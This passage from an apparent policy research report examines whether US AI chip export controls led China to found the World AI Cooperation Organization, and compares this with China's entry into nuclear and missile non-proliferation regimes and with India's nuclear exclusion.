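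The next few months will make the causes harder to separate. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Lianhe Zaobao's *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触* reports that members of Congress are trying to add tighter chip controls to the annual defence bill, including limits on cloud access and a requirement that exported chips report their location. The trade truce runs out on 10 January, five weeks before the licensing deadline for existing data-centre customers. If the AI dialogue collapses along with the farm talks, the wider trade conflict will be the most likely cause. If China suspends only the AI dialogue and cites the chip rules, there will be much better evidence for the weak form of the argument than there is now.

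## What is the World AI Cooperation Organization, and did compute denial cause it?

The chip controls probably gave China an extra reason to found WAICO, but it would probably have founded something similar without them. China kept attending Western-led forums and discussing AI risk with Washington while the controls were in force, but the Chinese argument also predicts that exclusion will push China to build its own bodies. WAICO, which went from a proposal in a speech to a signed treaty in less than a year, looks like a good example. However, its founding agreement contains little on safety, and many of its members have never faced a chip ban like China's.

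### From a speech to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said it would first draft technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Xi Jinping promoted the idea at the APEC summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November. In February 2026 President Vladimir Putin backed it in talks with Xi, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026). By June China was stepping up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

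Representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before the annual World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more states signed later that month: Dominica on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania on 31 July, according to Sputnik's *多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

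China itself ratified that month. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) relays a foreign ministry briefing on the decision, which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, made at its 25th meeting. *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*, in the Italian newspaper La Verità, reports that spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify.

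### Is the agreement in force?

The agreement may already be in force, but that is unconfirmed. It needs only three ratifications, according to an article-by-article review by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. China's is one, and Russia's is probably the second. On 18 November the Russian government published a decree, signed by Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin, that "accepts" the agreement, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. In treaty law, acceptance can bind a state just as ratification can. But under the decree the Russian foreign ministry must also notify Beijing, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026), and Russia's consent would normally count only once China has received that notice.

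*Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, on the Russian business site Klerk, says the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026. But it gives the same date for the Russian decree and names no third state that has ratified. A third state may have ratified with little publicity, but it seems more likely that Klerk mistook the decree's date for the treaty's. China keeps the treaty's official records, so an announcement from Beijing that a third state had consented would settle the question.

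Even if WAICO now exists in law, it may have very few full members for a while, because a signature alone does not make a state a party. Magliveras notes that nobody can know when the other signatories will ratify, and he thinks the organisation's future will be in doubt unless the number of full members rises substantially.

### How the organisation works

Magliveras lists four purposes in Article 2. Members are to develop human-centred AI that is available to all, expand international cooperation in an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment", narrow the gap in access to AI between countries, and deal with AI's risks together. Under Article 3, WAICO will match members that need AI products or skills with members that can supply them, help countries build expertise, coordinate their technical standards, and encourage open-source development. It will also work with other international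 organisations.

WAICO's only permanent organs are a Council of all members, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council can also admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers and set up working groups, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy.

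The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can pass a decision. With 38 members, a quorum is 26. If only those 26 voted, 18 members, less than half of the membership, could pass a decision. If all 38 voted, 13 could block one. China has no veto in Magliveras's account, although it will have other influence as founder and host. At the start, with only three members, two governments would make a quorum and could take decisions in the name of a world body.

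WAICO's funding will come mainly from annual contributions, scaled according to the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. WAICO can also earn revenue from joint projects, and it can accept donations from governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the donation does not distort the organisation's purposes. A Chinese AI company could therefore help fund the body that coordinates technical standards for its products. Whether that becomes a problem depends on financial rules the Council has not yet written.

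Any state may apply to join, and the agreement sets no criteria beyond the Council's approval. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and pay what it owes.

### What the agreement provides on safety

Four provisions in Magliveras's account bear on safety:

- One of the purposes in Article 2 is to address AI's "risks, challenges and impacts" collectively, while promoting AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy.
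- Under Article 3, WAICO will align and coordinate members' governance rules and technical standards, build consensus on policy and share best practices.
- Article 3 also gives it the task of promoting global AI governance and convergence with the process at the United Nations.
- The same article limits WAICO to civilian AI, which leaves out the military questions that the summits in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña dealt with.

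Only the first mentions risk directly, without specifying which risks. The ministers who met in Seoul in May 2024 gave examples of severe risks and agreed to work out thresholds for them. The accounts of WAICO's agreement contain nothing so specific.

| Does the agreement provide for... | What Magliveras and SESEC describe |
|---|---|
| Testing of AI models? | No duty to test; members could exchange methods as "best practices" |
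| Reporting of accidents? | No reporting system |
| Binding standards? | Coordination of standards; no stated power to impose them |
| Shared compute? | Wider access to AI technologies and services; no common pool of chips |
| Membership of other bodies? | No restriction |

The missing items are unlikely but possible, since a summary can leave out a clause. The Council could also add items. Magliveras imagines WAICO adopting legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty, and thinks the UN would find them hard to ignore. Binding rules would go well beyond coordination, and many members might object. The chair of the July conference set out respect for national sovereignty as one of WAICO's principles, according to BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, and a government that takes this principle seriously will not want 18 others to write its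 AI rules.

Kenya's case suggests that WAICO members can also belong to Western-led bodies. Kenya had joined the international network of AI safety institutes by November 2024 and is a founding member of WAICO. If it can learn testing methods from the network and send officials to WAICO's training courses, WAICO gives it little reason to reject the network.

### Who joined and who stayed away

SESEC's list of 37 members has 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). No G7 or EU state signed. Magliveras thinks some governments will never be interested because they already have their own rules, such as the EU's AI Act, and that WAICO's promoters were not aiming at Western states. The Western states' absence differs from China's absence from the network of safety institutes, because WAICO's agreement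 is open to everyone, while China is not known to have been invited to join the network.

Many developing countries also stayed out, including India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Mexico. More than 100 countries sent representatives to the conference that opened in Shanghai the day after the signing, but most are not among the 37 founders. WAICO's membership overlaps considerably with that of BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China, and Magliveras mentions a suggestion that WAICO is an offshoot of it. However, India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates belong to BRICS and are not on SESEC's list.

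If states joined WAICO because they were denied chips, most of its members should be countries that American rules cut off. Some are, notably Russia and Iran, but Kenya, Senegal, Serbia and Oman had no comparable grievance when they signed.

The American rule of November 2026 lists Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia as places with a high risk of chips being diverted. All three had signed up to WAICO four months earlier, so the rule cannot be why they joined. The overlap also does not show that Washington was punishing WAICO members, because the same list includes Singapore and Thailand, which are not among the 37. Singapore even belongs to Pax Silica.

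The rule could still make membership more useful to them. An Indonesian company that now needs an American licence to import Nvidia chips has more reason to consider Huawei's, and a platform that matches buyers with suppliers might help it find a seller. But Indonesia's government also has a new reason to stay on good terms with Washington, which decides on the licences.

### Why members say they joined

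Russia has given the fullest public explanation. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that Russia was one of the few countries with its own large language models, and that cooperation would let it share its experience and learn from the best foreign practice. He also expected membership to help sell Russian technology abroad, according to Interfax. If any member other than China had reason to complain about chips, it was Russia, but Grigorenko presented his country as a supplier of AI. He came closest to complaining when he called for transparent rules on "extraterritorial technologies", which could equally mean foreign technology platforms or American export law. However, a minister announcing a success would be unlikely to dwell on shortages.

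The Russian foreign ministry gave a more political reason. It wants fair arrangements that let states develop their own AI, and it expects WAICO to support negotiations at the United Nations, according to Rambler's *Россия присоединилась к созданию новой мировой организации по ИИ*, citing TASS. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping AI's future, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

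Smaller members probably had more practical reasons for joining. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Veronika Blablová argues that WAICO attracts members because it might give them AI capabilities they lack. She adds that confusing changes in American policy could make China look like the steadier partner. Her examples are short-lived export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models and government reviews of new models before release. These policies concern access to American models, not chips, and they affect countries that the US government does not want to contain. This is an outsider's inference, but it would explain the membership better than a shared grievance about compute.

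### The case that chip controls caused it

The best evidence that compute denial caused WAICO is what its founders said. Li proposed the organization in the same speech in which he attacked technological monopoly and restrictions. Article 2's wording on an open and non-discriminatory environment is about as close to a complaint about export controls as the drafters could get without putting off cautious governments.

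Chinese commentators make the connection more openly. Xu (2025), writing for the state broadcaster CGTN, introduced the proposal as a response to "deepening fractures across the global technology landscape". According to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a Chinese research institute contrasts WAICO's path for AI governance with an American one built on export controls and exclusive groups. So supporters of WAICO do present it as an answer to American policy. But a government can use a grievance to promote an organisation it wanted for other reasons, and this grievance would appeal to many of the countries China hoped to recruit.

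Some reports also overstate the link. La Verità writes that Xi openly criticised American limits on chip exports when he announced WAICO in July 2026, but the published text of his speech mentions neither chips nor export controls.

The timing is weaker evidence than it seems on whether compute denial led China to propose WAICO. Li proposed it six months after the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, but he did so at the World AI Conference, which has taken place every year since 2018. China would probably have chosen the conference for such an announcement whatever Washington had done that year. The original chip controls were almost three years old by then. According to Xinhua, Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which would shorten the delay, but the 2023 text only backed discussions on an institution within the UN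 framework.

China also did not slow its work on WAICO when the controls eased. The United States opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026, Putin endorsed WAICO in February, and the signing took place in July. China announced its ratification shortly before the November rule on rented computing power. This counts only a little against the claim that compute denial caused WAICO, since the easing was small and Chinese companies ordered few H200s.

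### Other reasons to found it

WAICO would be a poor way to address a chip shortage. None of the other members makes chips that could replace Nvidia's, and SESEC notes that most of them have limited technological capabilities. The Chinese government would get more compute from building a chip factory or making a deal with Washington.

China also founded international bodies, such as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, long before anyone restricted its access to AI chips. It recently set up a World Data Organization in Beijing, which SESEC describes as the northern counterpart to WAICO in Shanghai. Chip controls give China no obvious reason to found an organisation for data governance. It seems more likely that China wants a leading role in governing digital technology generally, including AI.

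Older bodies where China is influential have the same agenda. Leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that includes China, Russia and India, have called for closer coordination of AI "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards", as quoted in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. WAICO's Article 3 has almost the same phrase.

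China has a clear commercial motive for backing WAICO. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, argues in CEIAS's collection that China wants to make its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the default around the world. American laboratories charge high prices for closed models, so cheap Chinese models win users in poorer countries. WAICO would give Chinese companies regular contact with those countries' governments. García Herrero doubts that the strategy will make money, because it is hard to charge much for models that others can copy freely.

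Chip controls might have contributed to this motive indirectly. A country that cannot buy American hardware builds its own, and then wants foreign customers to spread the cost. However, the United States also wants foreign customers, as its reasons for allowing H200 sales showed, even though nobody was withholding chips from it.

Another possible cause is exclusion from rule-making. China had no part in the leaders' talks on AI safety at Bletchley and Seoul and does not belong to the network of safety institutes. SESEC reads WAICO as the product of years of work to "shape an alternative governance architecture, rather than accepting existing rules". CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a podcast page from the Tsinghua centre where Xiao Qian works, stresses that WAICO gives developing countries more of a voice. If exclusion from rule-making was the main motive, inviting China to join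 the network might have done more to prevent WAICO than supplying it with chips. Under the theory of contested multilateralism, though, we would expect China to have first tried and failed to change the existing bodies, and there is no public record that it ever asked to join the network.

### What would separate these explanations?

China probably had several of these motives at once. They do lead to different expectations about how it will run WAICO.

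| Main cause | Evidence that would support it | What is known so far |
|---|---|---|
| Compute denial | Planning papers that respond to chip rules; members sharing computing power; less effort when controls ease | Speeches link the two; the work went on after the easing of January 2026 |
| Exclusion from rule-making | A rejected Chinese request to join the network of safety institutes; WAICO tests that compete with the network's | No known request; coordinating standards is one of WAICO's functions |
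| Spreading Chinese technology | Most money and staff going to projects that use Chinese models | A platform to match supply and demand; a Chinese weather-warning system promised to 30 countries |
| Influence among developing countries | Heavy spending on training; members voting with China at the UN | 5,000 training places promised over five years |

Planning papers from before July 2025 would be the best evidence, but the Chinese government is unlikely to publish them. A large change in American policy would provide the next best evidence. If Washington let Chinese companies buy any chip they liked and Beijing kept funding WAICO as before, compute denial could at most explain how the organisation began. If Beijing lost interest, the claim that compute denial caused WAICO would be much more plausible than it is now. The November rule offers a weaker test, because China might respond by asking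 WAICO to address access to compute, which the known provisions cover only in general terms.

Compute denial looks like a contributing cause. It gave Li a theme for his speech and may have made the project more urgent. Each of the other three motives would have given China a reason to found an organisation much like this one, and they fit the agreement's contents better.

### Rival, UN supplement or development club?

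People who see WAICO as a rival to Western institutions point to its leadership and membership. The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play* calls it China's clearest attempt yet to build AI governance outside Western influence, and notes that no Western country signed.

Michael Caster, who works on China for the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, gives a more careful version in CEIAS's collection. He thinks WAICO can gradually change what people accept as good practice by training officials, setting standards and bringing governments together, without having to replace any existing body. Its members can then, in his view, promote Chinese approaches in more powerful forums. He calls Serbia's membership a wake-up call for Europe.

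Caster's concern, however, is human rights. He expects WAICO to spread the idea that each state may control information within its borders as it likes, which conflicts with the European approach to AI law. That dispute is serious, but it need not extend to norms against dangerous capabilities. A government can censor its chatbots and still want to know whether they help people make a biological weapon, a risk that China's own AI Safety Governance Framework covers. WAICO would compete with existing safety norms only if it adopted conflicting tests or discouraged members from taking part in other countries' tests, and there is no sign of either yet.

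Guterres and the Russian foreign ministry describe WAICO as supporting the United Nations, and one of its functions is convergence with the UN process. Formally, it is an independent body outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026). The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in the same month as the signing in Shanghai, but Magliveras writes that such initiatives cannot produce binding rules and that newcomers will therefore try to take over the UN's role.

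WAICO could also help China inside the UN, where Blablová expects it to become a standing base of support for Chinese positions. Its 38 founding members are about a fifth of the UN's 193, too few to pass a General Assembly resolution alone but a good start. Caster adds that China prefers UN processes where governments make the decisions to ones that also give companies and civil society a role, such as the Internet Governance Forum. If they are right, WAICO would strengthen the UN while pushing it in a direction that many Western governments oppose.

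For now, "development club" describes WAICO best. SESEC lists WAICO's work priorities as building expertise in developing countries, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN, with no separate priority for safety. According to Mchunu, Guo said when China ratified that the focus would be practical cooperation and capacity building in the Global South. Mchunu's summary of Guo's remarks does not mention the guidelines that Ma had put first in July 2025. Blablová thinks WAICO mostly puts China's existing work with individual developing countries under one name.

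She also notes that WAICO treats safety and governance as a matter of distributing AI to states that lack it. To a minister in Lesotho or Togo, the more obvious danger may be that her country never gets useful AI, and she may see little point in discussing thresholds for models that nobody there can build. If 38 governments come to use "AI safety" mainly to mean access to AI, Western officials may find it harder to win their support for limits on dangerous models. Most of these governments, though, had no advanced laboratories to regulate, so the norm would lose potential supporters but hardly any developers.

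The Chinese models that members adopt may matter more for safety than anything in the treaty. Blablová expects norms to spread more through infrastructure and software than through documents. She cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones. She argues that WAICO could make AI safer well beyond China if it encouraged stricter testing of the models its members use.

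## Did China join the nuclear and missile rules after being denied the technology?

China joined the nuclear rules, but it took decades, and by then it had its own nuclear weapons. WAICO and the chip controls are too recent to show how China treats a regime over a generation. The nuclear record is much longer and includes two different kinds of denial. The Soviet Union stopped helping China build a bomb and offered no way to win that help back. The United States later withheld reactors but was willing to sell them if China accepted rules on its nuclear exports, and China made its first promises in response to that offer.

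With missiles, China copied the exporters' rules into its own law and applied to join their group, which has never admitted it.

### From the Soviet cut-off to the bomb

China began its nuclear weapons programme in the mid-1950s, after repeated American nuclear threats. Soviet experts helped at first, but in June 1959 the Soviet government told China that it would not deliver the sample bomb and technical data it had promised. China carried on alone and tested its first device on 16 October 1964.

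The most detailed account of what followed is Medeiros's doctoral thesis, *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (2002), which draws on more than 70 interviews with Chinese and American officials and scholars. He later developed it into the book *Reluctant Restraint* (2007).

In these years China opposed nearly every international rule on nuclear weapons. It called the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 a conspiracy between the superpowers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bars its other members from having them. When states began signing it in 1968, the Communist Party's newspaper called it "an indenture imposed on non-nuclear states". Chinese leaders argued that the American and Soviet arsenals made other countries want the bomb, so the superpowers had to disarm first.

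More than fifty years before the chip controls, Beijing thus accused its rivals of using rules to protect a monopoly. But Medeiros concludes that China refused these agreements in the 1950s and early 1960s mostly because it wanted to develop its own weapons without constraints, so resentment was probably not the main reason.

Once China had nuclear weapons, its conduct changed before its official position did. Foreign Minister Chen Yi said in 1965 that it was unrealistic to ask China to help others make atomic bombs, and China reportedly turned down requests from Egypt and Libya. But it made a major exception for Pakistan. Medeiros thinks the two countries agreed to cooperate on nuclear weapons in 1976, and that China handed over a basic bomb design and some highly enriched uranium in the early 1980s. His evidence is declassified intelligence and the testimony of a deposed Pakistani leader,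 so the dates are uncertain. Investigators looking into the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan later found evidence of the design transfer, according to the Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls*.

### Reactors in return for promises

Deng Xiaoping's economic reforms gave China a reason to want power-station technology from the nuclear exporters. Energy shortages were leaving factories idle, and the government hoped to build 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. China's nuclear industry had worked almost entirely for the military and could not design or build power stations on that scale. American companies were the most attractive partners because only they had transferred complete reactor plans to other countries.

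American law required an agreement between the two governments before any company could sell China a reactor. Talks began in autumn 1981, but Washington halted them in 1982 because Chinese firms were selling nuclear material without safeguards to countries including Argentina and South Africa. Safeguards are the inspections and record-keeping that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

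China then quickly joined the IAEA, on 1 January 1984. That month Premier Zhao Ziyang said in a toast at the White House that China did not "advocate or encourage nuclear proliferation". China also promised to put all its nuclear exports under IAEA safeguards, a condition it had rejected in 1982. Medeiros thinks the American offer brought forward a decision that China was already likely to make. Britain and France also wanted China to join the IAEA before they signed nuclear trade agreements with it.

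China did not abandon the nuclear rules when the United States failed to keep its side of the bargain. The two countries signed the reactor agreement in July 1985, but Congress was worried about Chinese help to Pakistan and attached conditions that President Reagan was unwilling to certify. The agreement lay dormant for more than a decade. During that time China stayed in the IAEA, accepted additional safeguards duties at home in 1989, and agreed in 1993 to report its nuclear imports and exports. However, it could still look to France and other suppliers for reactors, so losing the American ones hurt less than losing Nvidia's best chips does now.

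### Why China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992

Chinese officials began to debate NPT membership around 1987. They noticed that China was opposing a treaty that would add almost nothing to its obligations, since its existing promises already matched most of the treaty's duties. The treaty also recognises as a nuclear-weapon state any country that tested a device before 1 January 1967. China had first done so a little over two years before that date, so it could join and keep its arsenal.

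Joining became easier to defend. The superpowers had started to cut their arsenals, notably with a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which weakened China's main objection. More developing countries had joined, so China could no longer easily claim to speak for them by staying out. Some Chinese analysts also hoped the NPT would help keep Japan and Taiwan from building nuclear weapons.

China's immediate motive for joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was to improve its reputation. It had been isolated since its army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. Two years later, France announced that it would join the NPT, which would have left China as the only declared nuclear power outside the treaty. China announced that it would join too in August 1991, during a visit by Japan's prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, the first G7 leader to visit since the killings.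 Japan had provided about 70% of the development aid China received and had suspended much of it. China formally joined in 1992.

Medeiros credits American policy with influencing many of China's other decisions, but he finds no such influence on its decision to join the NPT. Yet he also writes that the United States made NPT membership a condition for reviving the reactor agreement, and that this won over China's nuclear industry. The offer seems to have gained the treaty some supporters in Beijing without determining China's decision.

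### Sanctions, export controls and the suppliers' club

The NPT does not specify which exports a member must control, so disputes continued after China joined. In early 1996 it became public that a Chinese firm had sold 5,000 custom-made ring magnets, parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, to the laboratory at the centre of Pakistan's weapons programme. Under American law, the sale could have cost US companies doing business in China $10 billion in loan guarantees. For three months Washington quietly approved no such loans. On 11 May China promised to give no more help to nuclear facilities outside IAEA safeguards, and the United States dropped the threat.

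Washington then set four conditions for activating the reactor agreement. China could not help Pakistan's unsafeguarded facilities or its weapons programme, and it had to join an export control body, have effective export controls at home, and limit nuclear cooperation with Iran. In 1997 China published regulations on nuclear exports for the first time and joined the Zangger Committee, a group of exporters that lists goods requiring safeguards. It also agreed to end future nuclear cooperation with Iran, although the NPT allowed such cooperation. By then, according to Medeiros, Chinese leaders cared more about the prospect of better relations with Washington than about the reactors.

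China's last step was to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members agree on what they will not sell. China had long criticised such groups as cartels of rich countries. Kerr and Boese report in *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups* that it applied on 26 January 2004. The group admitted it at the end of May. NTI's *China Enters Nuclear Suppliers Group* took the admission as a sign that Beijing was willing to act against proliferation, and noted that China could now help to improve the group's export rules.

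| Date | China's step | What had changed beforehand | What others were offering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | First nuclear test | Soviet help ended in 1959 | Nothing |
| 1984 | Joined the IAEA | Economic reform; energy shortages | American and European reactors |
| 1992 | Joined the NPT | Superpower arms cuts; isolation after Tiananmen | Better standing abroad; possible revival of the reactor agreement |
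| 1997 | Published nuclear export controls; joined the Zangger Committee | Threat of sanctions over the ring magnets | Activation of the reactor agreement; better relations |
| 2004 | Joined the NSG | Export rules already close to the group's | A say in the group's rules |

The disputes continued after China joined the NSG. In the month it joined, China agreed to build a second power reactor in Pakistan. A year later, Pakistani officials said China wanted to build more reactors there, which the Arms Control Association thought would break the group's guidelines.

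### Pressure or company?

Medeiros argues that American diplomacy had a "significant and enduring role" in these changes. In his account, sanctions and offers worked best when China's leaders accepted the norm, the government could control its exporters, and restraint did not clash with other foreign policy goals, such as arming Pakistan against India.

Johnston, in *Social States*, explains China's growing cooperation differently. He studied how Chinese diplomats behaved between 1980 and 2000 in international security bodies, including the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and the talks on a complete nuclear test ban. He found that they accepted more constraining commitments as they spent more time with their foreign counterparts. He says this can happen because newcomers copy how others do things (mimicking), seek approval and avoid embarrassment (social influence), or change their minds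 (persuasion). He puts much less emphasis on pressure from other states.

Medeiros and Johnston disagree about what moved China, but they also studied different decisions. Medeiros concentrates on exports, where Washington bargained directly with Beijing. He argues that China's growing international involvement, which might have changed its policy without American pressure, cannot explain why it restricted particular sales to Algeria, Iran and Pakistan right after American complaints. Johnston looks at multilateral bodies, where a bilateral deal was less often available.

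Medeiros's evidence is also compatible with Johnston's explanation. When the reactor talks began, China had no officials with expertise in nuclear non-proliferation. Medeiros writes that a community of specialists then grew mainly out of China's participation in multilateral arms control. Such specialists argued for joining the NPT, the one major step in the table where he sees no American influence. Participation in international bodies may therefore better explain why China came to accept the rules, while American pressure may better explain why it began to carry them out. Neither method can settle the question. Medeiros acknowledges that officials' memories can be selective and self-serving, and that the records needed to measure American pressure are still classified.

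If Johnston is right, keeping China out of the network of AI safety institutes may do more harm than denying it chips, because Chinese specialists lose the regular contact that changed their predecessors' views. If Medeiros is right, the United States can get more from China by offering something it wants, provided that people in Beijing already see some value in the rule.

### Missiles: following the rules from outside

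The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), founded in 1987, is an informal group of exporters that tries to stop the spread of missiles able to carry weapons of mass destruction. The United States began pressing China about missile sales that same year. China eventually agreed to follow the group's original guidelines but interpreted them narrowly, and the United States imposed sanctions four times between 1987 and 2001.

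Medeiros gives several reasons why China's missile exports were harder to curb than its nuclear exports. Chinese leaders saw no international norm against selling missiles and did not regard them as weapons of mass destruction. The aerospace industry was large, hard to control and keen to export. Missile sales also gave Beijing something to bargain with when Washington sold arms to Taiwan. American pressure still had some effect. By the early 2000s, Chinese firms had largely moved from selling whole missiles to selling parts and technology that also had civilian uses, although these sales still helped the missile programmes of Pakistan and Iran considerably.

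In August 2002 China issued missile export regulations with a control list almost identical to the MTCR's. *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2011), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that China borrowed from the group's guidelines and control list. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, in May 2004 the Commerce Ministry announced fines on two unnamed companies for breaking the missile rules, the first time it had made such a punishment public.

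China also tried to join. After talks with the group's members in June 2004, its foreign ministry said the chairman had promised "positive consideration" (Rediff's *China ready to join MTCR to control missile proliferation* (2004)). China applied in July. A US official told the Arms Control Association that the members, meeting in Seoul in October, could not reach the consensus required for admission because some doubted that China would meet their export standards. The members did not consider the application in 2005. British and Russian officials gave China more credit for progress than American officials did, but all the members agreed that it still had to do much more to block sensitive exports. The application was still under review more than twenty years later, according to NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, although the group admitted India in 2016.

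A state can thus adopt a club's rules without belonging to it, but outsiders may struggle to tell how well it applies them. In 2005, the Arms Control Association called enforcement the weakest part of China's system. Beijing did not publish how many licences it refused or violations it prosecuted, and it relied mainly on foreign intelligence to discover illegal sales. Missile-related exports to Iran continued while the application was pending. The United States imposed sanctions on the state arms company NORINCO in late 2004 and refused the company's offer to set up an internal compliance programme in exchange for lifting them.

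It is hard to say whether membership would have improved this record. The MTCR's members look for effective export controls before admitting a country, so China's weak enforcement was a reason for its exclusion, not simply a result of it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?*, supporters of admission argued that the United States would learn more about China's missile and space programmes and have more influence over them. China's reactor deals with Pakistan suggest that membership alone would not have been enough.

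China has also stayed out of the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary 2002 agreement that asks members to announce missile launches in advance, even though any state can join. *The Hague Code of Conduct and China* (2024) attributes China's absence partly to its reluctance to reveal too much about its ballistic missiles or accept limits on developing them.

AI safety may be following the same pattern as missile exports. China's AI Safety Governance Framework already covers several of the severe risks that worry Western governments, but nobody outside China can readily check how Chinese developers apply it. Inviting China into the network of safety institutes might make this easier to check, but only if China were willing to share test results.

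### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Denial had different effects depending on whether China could do anything to end it. China could not regain Soviet help by accepting a non-proliferation rule, and it built the bomb and attacked the treaties. Later, when it could get reactors by accepting safeguards, it accepted them. The present chip controls are closer to the Soviet case, since even the H200 licences do not depend on how Chinese developers test their models. However, China's government had also changed. Mao's government wanted a weapon and distrusted international bodies, while Deng's wanted foreign technology and trade, and this may explain the different outcomes as much as the terms on offer do.

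In the early 1960s, China's leaders argued that the spread of nuclear weapons to socialist countries would make war less likely. Today's leaders call for global AI rules and warn about loss of control, so they need less persuading that the danger is real.

The NPT required very little of China, however. China joined as one of five states with a recognised right to have nuclear weapons, after denying it the technology had failed to stop it from building them. AI has no equivalent status. An agreement on similar terms would let China keep its most advanced models and continue improving them, which would probably do little to reduce the risk. An agreement that capped training would require a sacrifice from China that the NPT did not.

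Nuclear rules also have a clear target, because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which is difficult to make and which inspectors can measure. Governments have not agreed on an equivalent for AI. Chips are the easiest part to count, and some proposals for a treaty modelled on the NPT would control them. But developers keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware, and anyone can copy a finished model as a file.

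China also took decades to join. It entered the IAEA 25 years after the Soviet cut-off and the NPT 33 years after it. Before it joined the NPT, it gave Pakistan a bomb design, which its later commitments could not undo. If a state denied compute takes even a third as long to accept rules on AI, the models those rules were written for will be long out of date.

The nuclear and missile record lends some support to the weak form of the Chinese argument, that controls damage trust and slow cooperation. Medeiros found that Beijing saw American missile defence plans as a threat to its nuclear deterrent, and in response went back on some promises to Washington and lost interest in new arms control treaties. China stayed in the NPT, which was a commitment to nearly every country in the world, but its officials had come to treat bilateral promises as political favours that depended on good relations.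 The AI dialogue and the incident channel of 2026 are bilateral, so a new dispute over chips could damage them more easily than it could damage China's commitments at the United Nations.

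## What happened in other cases of exclusion, and what separated joiners from outsiders?

China joined the main nuclear agreements after other governments offered it reactors and better standing, but one country's history cannot show whether excluded states generally do the same. The closest comparison is India, which lost most of its nuclear suppliers after a 1974 test. Four other cases concern human spaceflight, votes in development finance, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, and rules on cybercrime.

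When other governments offered an excluded state something it wanted in return for concessions it could tolerate, the state accepted at least some of their rules within about three years. Where acceptance took decades, most of that time passed before anyone made such an offer.

### India after its nuclear test

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a Canadian reactor that ran on American heavy water. Canada and the United States had supplied both for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) a year later in direct response, according to Hibbs (2024), in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*

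For 34 years India could buy little nuclear technology abroad. Western governments isolated it largely to push it and other outsiders into signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), according to *India, China & NPT* by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body sympathetic to India. India would have had to sign as a state without nuclear weapons, and it refused to do so because it distrusted China and Pakistan.

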